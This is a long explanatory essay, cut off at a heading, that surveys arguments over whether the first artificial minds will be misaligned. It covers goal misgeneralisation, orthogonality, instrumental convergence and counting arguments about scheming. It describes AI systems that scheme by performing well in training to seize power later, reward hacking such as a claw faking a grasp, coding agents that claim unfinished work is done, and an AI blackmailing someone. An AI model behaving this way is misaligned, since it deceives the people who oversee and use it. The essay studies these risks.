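# Will the First Artificial Minds Be Misaligned? The Arguments, and What Human Psychology Adds

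## What "first minds" and "misaligned" mean

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems whose goals and behaviour match what people want. Much of this work is motivated by the forecast that the first artificial minds will have goals that conflict with human values unless their makers take great care. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all foundational figures in computing, voiced versions of this worry decades ago, and specialists still disagree sharply about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts, reports that some researchers find human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI. Others consider this implausible because they expect either that AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

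Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "first minds". If it means the earliest AI systems able to pursue goals across many domains, then the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 arguably already qualify. Given an objective, these agents plan, search the web, write and run software, and change the plan when something fails. Other writers mean the first systems to match human researchers. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of mental work, such as formulating scientific theories or running a company. Still others mean the first superintelligence, a system far beyond any human in nearly every kind of thinking. Writers don't use these terms consistently. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and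 Dung, 2025) uses "AGI" for a system much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, and notes that others would call it a superintelligence.

The evidence and the stakes differ in each case. Researchers can run present agents and watch what they do. They have to extrapolate to the first human-level systems, but from machines that may well resemble them, and people may still be able to retrain a system that turns out badly. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so claims about one rest almost entirely on argument, and the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct. A person can consistently believe that present agents misbehave in small ways, that the first human-level systems will behave decently, and that a superintelligence would be catastrophic.

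### How developers make these systems

Engineers train a language model rather than writing its goals into it. They start with a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called "weights", can be adjusted. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human text, one fragment at a time. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. After weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has no fixed role.

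Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards, gives it one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies led to high reward and weakens the others. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding software, often called scaffolding, that supplies memory, tools and a way to act repeatedly.

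No one chooses a goal and installs it during this process. The algorithm favours weights that score well in training and, among those, weights that it can reach easily, for instance because they encode a simple solution. Ngo and colleagues point out that a capable model may understand what its developers wanted without adopting it as a goal, because learning what someone wants is different from learning to act on it.

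### Goals and generalisation

Ngo and colleagues define a system as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2018, is a clear example. It has learned models of the current state of its surroundings, the state each action would lead to, and the reward each state would bring. At every step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward, and moves towards the sequences that score best. If the reward model has come to represent some outcome in the world, that outcome is PlaNet's goal in a fairly literal sense. A language model has no separate component of this kind, but it may still represent outcomes and plans in its weights. How far existing networks do so is an open question.

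According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings. Many current AI agents meet that standard. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of such descriptions as good evidence of real agency. It concedes, however, that a language model may respond inconsistently to different users or prompts, so whether it has stable desires is largely an empirical question.

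Inferring a language model's goals from its behaviour is also harder than inferring an animal's. An observer who can assume that a dog wants food can work out from its movements what it believes about the food. With a language model, the observer often knows neither the beliefs nor the desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that several attributions may fit the same record equally well, and there may be no fact about which is right. Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this requires full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an experimenter free to redesign those environments. No commercial agent comes close to meeting those conditions.

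The uncertainty would matter less if training covered every situation that a system will meet. It never does, so much depends on how behaviour generalises, meaning what the system does in cases unlike those it trained on. Sometimes it generalises as intended. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too. But a system can also fail in new cases, and Ngo and colleagues distinguish failures of competence from failures in which the system competently pursues the wrong goal. They illustrate the second kind with a simple game in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had any use for them. Pursuing either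 goal, opening boxes or collecting keys, had led to much the same behaviour during training, so the rewards did not distinguish between them. Greater skill does not fix this problem, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately will just collect unneeded keys more efficiently.

Rewards can also go wrong during training. In another experiment, human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, but it learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

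Researchers disagree about how far such toy cases apply to large models. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that broad training makes this kind of error less likely, and that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to confuse keys with boxes. When he asked GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, about the hoarding strategy, its response rejected the idea as counterproductive. This is decent evidence about the model's knowledge, but weaker evidence about how it would behave after long reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, which is the situation that worries those who disagree with him.

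### What counts as misaligned

Definitions of misalignment differ on whether it concerns a system's goals or its behaviour, and on whose wishes set the standard. Ngo and colleagues call a goal misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, such as honesty and helpfulness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look at goals but compare them with what the designers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains both a goal-based definition and a behavioural one. Under the behavioural definition, a misaligned system has a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a system that faithfully serves the fraudulent company that developed it acts as its developer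 intends, but against the intentions of users and society.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the confusion to separate research traditions. In one, any output short of the most competent possible counts as misaligned. In another, the word applies to systems that worsen harmful social trends, even when they do exactly what their designers intended, as a recommender tuned for clicks might. In the tradition concerned with AI takeover, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is more reliable, but also more dangerous if its goals are bad.

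Goal-based definitions are also too broad. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal is undesirable, so the system counts as misaligned, but it is no cause for worry. The usual argument linking odd goals to danger is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that continues to exist, has resources, and keeps others from changing its goals. The argument is strongest when combined with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer from a system's intelligence what it will use those means for.

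Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent means precisely. He represents an agent's final goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score, and assumes that the scores are assigned at random, without favouring any outcome over another. Something is a convergent means if an agent with random goals of this kind would more likely than not have reason to pursue it.

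A toy case shows why keeping options open tends to be a convergent means. Suppose one door leads only to outcome A, and another to a free choice between B and C. If every ranking of the three is equally likely, A comes first a third of the time, so two-thirds of possible agents do better to take the second door, whatever A, B and C are. If each door instead offers two outcomes, all four different, neither door has this advantage. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent means, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which makes it a better guide to a superintelligence than to a coding agent.

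Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would serve the agent's goals. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. He suggests that the argument needs a much stronger notion of misalignment, such as "catastrophic underweighting", in which a system assigns significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than it should. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown such systems to be likely, but the definition is useful even to people who disagree with him, because it specifies which defect would cause the harm.

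A small case shows how much the definitions differ. A user asks a coding assistant to fix a program. The assistant edits the code, runs the tests, sees one fail, and says the job is finished without mentioning the failure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behavior in real systems, which fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. It calls these systems misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense".

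On a behavioural definition, the assistant is misaligned, because the user wanted an honest report and did not get one. If any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment, the assistant would have been misaligned even if it had admitted the failure, because the program is still broken. To apply a goal-based definition, we need to know why it didn't report the failed test. Perhaps the test dropped out of its working memory during a long session, in which case it is unreliable but its goals may be fine. Or perhaps reinforcement learning rewarded reports that looked complete, and it now aims to make its reports look complete. The transcript could be the same in either case. If the developer had trained it to hide failures so that the product would seem better, it would be aligned with the developer and misaligned with its users. None of this settles whether the assistant is misaligned in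 the sense of catastrophic underweighting, since an assistant could conceal every failed test and still give human control its full weight, or report every failure and give human control none.

Waiting to see whether the program crashes would not help either, because the standard has to be set before the result is known. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if harmful outcomes themselves count as proof of misalignment, the word comes to mean any kind of failure.

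### A mind without a clear goal

All the goal-based definitions assume that a mind has a goal to assess. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with pessimism about AI risk, expects that the first minds will not have a clearly defined goal. In a passage quoted in Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism*, Soares predicts "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" of makeshift, interconnected mechanisms, with no separate component that holds the goal while the rest of the mind works towards it. What such a mind eventually does would depend on how it reflects on itself and resolves its internal conflicts.

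This makes it harder to predict what a system will end up wanting. Suppose the coding assistant has one tendency to report honestly and another to please its user. In most tests both lead to the same answer, so good results are little evidence of which would prevail if a more capable successor began to examine and revise its own motives. Small differences in the starting mixture, or in the order in which the system noticed its conflicts, could change the outcome. On Soares's account, a system's eventual goals are hardest to predict while people can still correct it. He thinks a full superintelligence would have finished revising its motives and would behave as though it had a single objective, but by then it would not let anyone change that objective.

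Carlsmith reports an argument from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky that reflection could lead a mind to almost any values. False beliefs get corrected because they produce failed predictions, but values have no similar check. Carlsmith replies that human minds look like tangles too, and that people also reach new values by reflecting from different starting points, so the argument needs a further reason to expect the process to go worse in machines.

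Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take little comfort from the possibility that a tangled mind would be less single-minded, and so less inclined to seek power. They argue that a system capable enough to be called AGI would be able to plan, and that even a bundle of rules of thumb that survived training because they were useful might include dangerous ones. This is a fair answer to the claim that tangled minds are safe, but it doesn't show that they are hostile. A mind in which most of the mechanisms favour honesty might or might not settle into honesty, and Soares's description alone isn't enough to estimate how likely either outcome is.

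Forecasting conflict from that uncertainty requires three further claims: that most possible minds differ from people in what they value, that training will not reliably pick out the exceptions, and that the resulting difference will be large enough to matter. A difference that matters may mean a broken program and a misleading report in a present agent, but in a superintelligence it could mean that people permanently lose control of their future.

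## The range of possible minds, and whether intelligence fixes goals

The forecast of conflict starts from the claim that minds could differ far more than human experience suggests, both in what they want and in how they think. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of this range in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), which imagines a map of every possible mind design. All human minds fit inside a tiny dot. A region of transhuman minds surrounds the dot. These minds may be much smarter than we are, but we would still recognise them as people. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman mind might grow into. Minds too strange to count even as posthuman, including many possible AIs, lie outside that region.

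On this view, "artificial intelligence" covers a vast range of designs, whereas "human" names a natural kind. Yudkowsky suggests that two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, since the person and the petunia share some molecular machinery inherited from a common ancestor, and two AIs need not share anything similar. The question of what AIs will want can therefore be answered only for a particular AI.

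Human minds occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, which is hard to take seriously because we spend our lives noticing the differences between people. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. Their personalities seem very different, yet their brains had the same layered cortex and the same types of neuron. Bostrom adds in a footnote that seemingly small differences can have profound effects on function, so we can't judge from anatomy alone how close two people's values are.

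The idea is older than Yudkowsky's map. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman rejected both a simple division between things with and without minds and a smooth scale between them. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he later called for studying many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, through the sets of requirements, or "niches", that each kind meets. This is more useful for forecasting than picturing a dot in a large sphere, because the systems that companies build have to satisfy particular demands, and those demands will confine them to some parts of the space.

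### Why human minds are so alike

Yudkowsky attributes the dot to sexual reproduction. Complex biological machinery, whether a wing or a mental mechanism, depends on many genes working together. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, natural selection favours B very little until A is common. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by one person in ten. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. The full adaptation almost never appears, so its benefits hardly affect whether the genes spread. Even someone who has all six will usually pass on only some of them to each child. Complex machinery therefore tends to accumulate gene by gene, with each gene becoming nearly universal before others come to depend on it.

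Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make the scholarly version of this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They accept that people differ genetically in thousands of ways, but argue that people share the same psychological mechanisms and that inherited psychological differences are mostly differences of degree in the components of those mechanisms. The same inherited programme can also produce different results in different environments. For example, diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but it can't turn her into another species.

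There are exceptions. Yudkowsky allows for complex differences between the sexes, because neither sex can eliminate the other. Commenters on his essay pointed out that selection can also preserve several inherited types if each does better when it is rare. One added that gene B can start to spread when only a fifth of the population carries gene A, provided that B does no harm without A. Selection for B is then just five times weaker than if everyone carried A. These objections show that Yudkowsky's phrase "necessarily universal" is too strong, but they don't make it likely that some people have elaborate mental machinery that everyone else lacks.

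None of this constrains engineers. Replying to a commenter, Yudkowsky observes that people can make many coordinated changes to an artefact at once, which evolution can't do. AI designs could therefore vary much more widely than human brains do. But they may not, because developers copy one another's methods and train on much the same human text, which could make their systems similar.

### Claims about all minds and claims about some

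Yudkowsky points out that even if we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are up to two to the power of a trillion of them, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each one is another chance for the claim that all these minds have some property to be false, and for the claim that at least one has it to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, makes the same point with a billion yes-or-no design choices.

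Suppose that each of *N* designs has a small chance *p* of lacking some property, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them have the property is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*). With *N* this large, this probability is practically zero even if *p* is one in a trillion trillion, so at least one design almost certainly lacks the property.

Real designs are not independent draws, however, and for some properties *p* is exactly zero, so trying more designs doesn't help. If minds are a kind of software, as Yampolskiy assumes, then no mind can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, because Turing proved that no program can. The argument is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about the psychology of all minds, but it can't refute a claim that follows from logic or from what it is to be a mind. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this,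 since he promises a mind with almost any "logically consistent" property.

Distrust of claims about all minds of a certain type should apply equally to optimists and pessimists. "Every superintelligence would be kind" and "every superintelligence would want us dead" are both such claims, and both are probably false. Arbital draws the hopeful conclusion that even if most designs have some unwelcome property, there may be an unusual one that lacks it, which engineers could look for. Claims about some possible mind are much safer, but they are nearly useless as forecasts, because minds that hate people and minds that love them are both possible.

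A forecast needs something in between, such as a claim about most minds or about the minds that a particular method of construction produces. We often make such claims about people. *Mind Design Space* (Alignment Forum, 2009) points out that we can be fairly sure a stranger feels anger, sees and hears, and speaks a language, because we know what process produced human beings. For AI systems, a claim about "most" also requires a way to weight the designs. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds, so without a limit on size there is no finite total to take a majority of.

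### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom applies this thinking to how goals relate to intelligence. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with minor exceptions, every point on the graph is a mind that could exist. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

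The main argument for the thesis is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. For example, an engineer could replace the model that scores outcomes in PlaNet, the planning agent described earlier, and keep the model that predicts them. In surroundings that the prediction model already covered, the agent would then plan just as well towards a quite different goal.

Bostrom's claim that such minds "could exist" is modest, and he says in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) goes further. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions such as AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and as physically possible machines. He then argues that if people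 can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and he extends this conclusion to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or indirectly.

Even Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis is about what people *could* build. To predict from it which goals AI systems will actually have, we also need to know how developers make them and which goals that process tends to produce.

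Bostrom also claims, separately from the thesis, that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This was a natural view in 2012, because a programmer can define pi in a line of code, while nobody can define human welfare in code. The comparison is less clear for language models, because their developers don't write in a final goal. Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of writing about human welfare, and rewarding it for correct digits of pi would not necessarily make digits its final goal. Bostrom could still be right about the first superintelligence, but he would need an argument about training to show it.

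### Would a very intelligent mind discover what is right?

The oldest objection to the thesis comes from moral philosophy. If there are objective truths about right and wrong, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding them. If anyone who really understands such a truth is also moved to act on it, a superintelligence would have good goals.

This argument fails if David Hume's theory of motivation is right. Hume held that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire, so an agent could believe every moral truth and remain indifferent. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, though, and Bostrom tries not to depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing corresponding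 to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also considers an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit regards this preference as irrational. Bostrom says he can agree that the man is irrational in this sense and still count him as very intelligent, because the man might be superb at predicting events and arranging his life so that all the agony falls on Tuesdays.

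*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary on his later book, shows how far the thesis depends on defining intelligence as means-end reasoning. A critic who thinks that real intelligence includes wisdom will feel that Bostrom has changed the subject. But his definition picks out the ability that makes a system powerful, and if an AI can outplan its makers, they have little reason to care whether it counts as wise.

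A better version of the objection would accept the definition and argue that the two abilities occur together in practice. Perhaps any mind good enough at forming true beliefs about physics and economics would also form true beliefs about ethics, and be motivated by them. Bostrom has only described ways this could fail. He hasn't ruled it out, and some minds may work this way. But anyone relying on moral discovery for safety would have to show that none of those failures will occur in the system being built, and I know of no argument in this literature that comes close to showing that.

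### Goals that some minds could not hold

Bostrom acknowledges that some combinations of intelligence and goals on his graph can't exist. A very simple system such as a thermostat can't have a very complicated goal like justice, because it lacks the memory to represent it. A system also needs processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, to connect its goals to its decisions. Other combinations might exist only briefly. For example, a brilliant mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay brilliant for long.

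These exceptions offer little reassurance about a superintelligence. A simple mind lacks the memory to hold complex goals, and human values are about as complex as goals get, but a mind of any size can have a simple goal. No mind can achieve a contradictory goal, such as drawing a square circle, but many consistent goals would be just as bad for us.

A more serious complication is that an agent's goals can change over time. Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might deliberately alter its own final goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others could trust it in a bargain. It might already want to become compassionate. Or it might discard part of a complicated goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. An agent's intelligence and circumstances can therefore affect which goals it keeps, even if any level of intelligence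 can be combined with any goal at a given moment. This matters for the tangled minds that Soares expects, whose goals are still unsettled when they begin to reflect. But it gives no general reason to expect the changes to favour human beings.

### Do knowledge and values develop together?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, disputes the separation between intelligence and values. He argues that the two evolved together in living things. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both a prediction and a judgement. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out everything else.

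Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs filters of this kind because no agent can examine everything that might turn out to be relevant, which AI researchers call the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. An agent that compared every option against a single final goal would never finish. Language models avoid this by going straight to plausible continuations, and they learn what is plausible from people whose writing reflects their values. Heylighen says a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

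Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most of its options, but the filter doesn't have to contain good values. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10^88 sequences of moves, because they use shortcuts tuned to winning. Programmers could tune similar shortcuts to losing. Heylighen's account of evolution also supports this. He says that natural selection gave animals an appetite for dominance along with their intelligence, so some of the values that developed alongside their knowledge were ruthless.

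The thesis also doesn't require an agent obsessed with one simple goal. An agent's final goals could be a bundle of competing aims, like those Heylighen finds in people and language models, and such a bundle can be good or bad. Crime novels and court reports are full of plans for murder and theft, so there is also reason to doubt Heylighen's claim that the training texts are highly unlikely to include them. A model that predicts such writing well has to learn how murderers and thieves think, even if its own output usually sounds more respectable.

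Heylighen makes two concessions that narrow his conclusion further. He accepts that an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. He also warns that AI agents able to copy themselves and vary could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with people for electricity. If so, capable systems could have hostile values.

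Present language models learn their knowledge and their values from the same human text, so the two are not independent, and some combinations of them will occur far more often than others. If developers build the first human-level systems in a similar way, this is a serious reason not to treat every goal as equally probable in those systems. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that has moved far from that text through later training or by revising itself.

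### From possible goals to a forecast

Tarsney states the thesis modestly. Training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular. This means we can't count on AI becoming good simply by becoming intelligent, but it doesn't establish how likely bad goals are. In Tarsney's reconstruction, the argument for catastrophe also requires that AI systems tend to pursue power by default, that it is very hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed this tendency, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic for people. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

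Bostrom thinks AI can be predictable even if the orthogonality thesis is true. If designers can reliably give a system the goal they choose, we can predict its behaviour from their intentions. If engineers copy a human brain in enough detail, the copy may inherit the original person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And if nobody knows a system's final goals, instrumental convergence may still suggest what it will seek as a means to them. Language models don't fit neatly into these cases, because their developers only partly control their goals, and the models learn from human writing without being copies of anyone's brain. To estimate what goals the first human-level systems will have, we have to start with how that kind of training selects among possible goals.

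## The counting argument: from possible minds to probable ones

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because there are many ways for it to happen and few ways for it not to. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose. Applied to the goals of AI systems, the argument goes like this:

1. Many different goals would lead a system to behave well during training.
2. People could accept only a few of those goals.
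3. Nothing in training favours the acceptable goals strongly enough to make up for how few there are.
4. So the trained system will probably have an unacceptable goal.

The counting argument is better than a bare appeal to the number of strange minds that could exist, because it covers only the goals that training doesn't rule out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that most arrangements of car parts don't make a car, yet engineers build cars, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training likewise rules out nearly every possible setting of a network's weights.

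The risk depends on how likely training is to produce each of the goals that fit it. Suppose that 1,000 goals fit the training and that 10 of them are acceptable. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of getting an acceptable one is 1%. Now suppose that training is *r* times as likely to produce any given acceptable goal as any given unacceptable one. The chance becomes 10*r* / (10*r* + 990), which is about 50% if *r* is 100 and about 91% if *r* is 1,000. But *r* can also be less than one. If human raters reward flattery, for instance, training may favour a wish to please over a wish to be honest, which would lower the chance below 1%.

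Real training has no list of 1,000 goals, and no single factor would describe all of them. But the example shows that two people can agree on the count and still make forecasts 90 percentage points apart. The count matters more when it is extreme. If only one goal in a million is acceptable, a factor of 1,000 still leaves the chance at about 0.1%.

### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

Carlsmith asks whether an AI will scheme, which is a narrower question than whether it will be misaligned. A schemer, in his sense, performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The agent that hoarded keys had the wrong goal but no such plan, so it was not a schemer. A system that wanted only a high reward on its current task would not be one either, even if it lied to get the reward.

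He thinks schemers deserve special attention partly because so many goals could lead a model to scheme. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything, such as to maximize the number of paperclips or staples over all of future time. Whatever it wants, it collects coins now so that its developers will keep it and leave its goals alone, and it waits for a chance to take power.

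All of this assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith doubts. Training might keep changing the model's goals even while it schemes, or the model might never get enough power to make the effort worthwhile. In either case, most of those long-term goals would give it no reason to behave well in training, so they would no longer belong in the count.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of arguing from the number of schemers. One, which he calls the strict counting argument, is that most models that score well are schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. This assumes that each model is equally likely. Carlsmith isn't convinced, and compares the inference to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. Bob's town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what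 he likes, we may be inclined to spread our guesses over cuisines instead of restaurants. Training might likewise favour one class of models, even if that class has few members.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal", but it accounts for a good part of his estimate of the risk. He gives about a 25% chance that a model will be scheming to a substantial degree if developers use standard methods to train it and it is goal-directed, somewhat better than human and aware of its own situation. He thinks the risk grows with more powerful systems.

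He also shows why training needn't produce a schemer even if possible schemers vastly outnumber the alternatives. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that fits the training, a ratio of roughly a million trillion trillion to one. If each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But a step can only work against schemers if something about them makes them score worse. If a schemer behaves exactly like an honest model, training won't favor the honest one unless the scheming itself puts the schemer at a disadvantage.

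### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, it must learn a fairly specific rule, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to learn the rule, so by the strict argument, training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

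They count the possibilities for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Ruling out the assignments that get any of those wrong shortens the number by fewer than 4,300 digits, and nearly all the assignments that remain give nonsense for every other pair. Someone who thought the remaining assignments equally likely would be certain that the network could not add new numbers. Yet such networks do generalise to new problems, and wider networks, which can represent even more bad assignments, usually generalise better.

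Real networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, though ordinary training doesn't tend to find them. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks got nearly all their training examples right but did little better than chance on new ones, and many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

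Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into scheming and not scheming, an AI has a 50% chance of scheming. A die can come to rest on any of six faces, but if we count every orientation in space as equally likely, we should expect to see dice balanced on their corners. People trust the principle with dice only because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up.

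Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. Carlsmith describes a picture in which a mind has a "goal slot" that could hold any goal, with separate machinery for achieving it. They think training is more likely to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour. This resembles the tangle that Soares expects, though his conclusion is much more pessimistic. In a later comment, Belrose explains that their objection to indifference doesn't depend on this view of goals. They argued against the goal slot in case someone tried to defend indifference by applying it to goals alone.

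The AI researcher Alex Turner, who had written papers deriving power-seeking from counts of this sort, makes a related objection. He thinks the scheming and overfitting arguments are both wrong to count functions, the different ways of turning inputs into outputs. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and training is more likely to find a function that a large share of the settings produce. To estimate the chance of scheming, we would need to know what share of settings lead to it. Turner thinks nobody understands networks well enough to know this, so the counting argument provides essentially no evidence.

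Turner's conclusion applies only to models that go through pretraining and light reinforcement learning from human feedback. He explicitly excludes systems trained to act as autonomous agents, and says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy. Belrose and Pope go much further, putting the chance that future systems will spontaneously start to scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example can't support a number that low. It shows that treating all possibilities as equally likely leads to terrible predictions about neural networks, which undermines one argument for scheming but isn't evidence that scheming is unlikely.

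They need their other claim for that, which is that training has biases that work against schemers. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer would have to behave very differently when it noticed a subtle cue that it could now escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but they give it only a few lines in the essay.

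Carlsmith replied that he would have been willing to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had checked. He thinks being wrong about it doesn't mean he should now ignore every similar consideration. He returns to Bob, whose town now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that Bob played golf last week, that tells us something about how he likes to spend his afternoons, but it doesn't make us confident that he didn't eat Chinese food.

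To argue that training avoids schemers because it avoids overfitting, we need some property that networks which generalise have and schemers lack. Carlsmith says he has not yet heard a convincing candidate. Consistency can't be that property, because a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, and only its circumstances change. He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems sensible to give each person a probability of around one in a thousand, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random.

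I think this reply justifies caution, because someone who knows nothing about what training favours shouldn't be 99.9% sure that it won't produce a schemer. But the reply doesn't justify a probability of 25%, or any other particular number.

### Counting by simplicity or by volume

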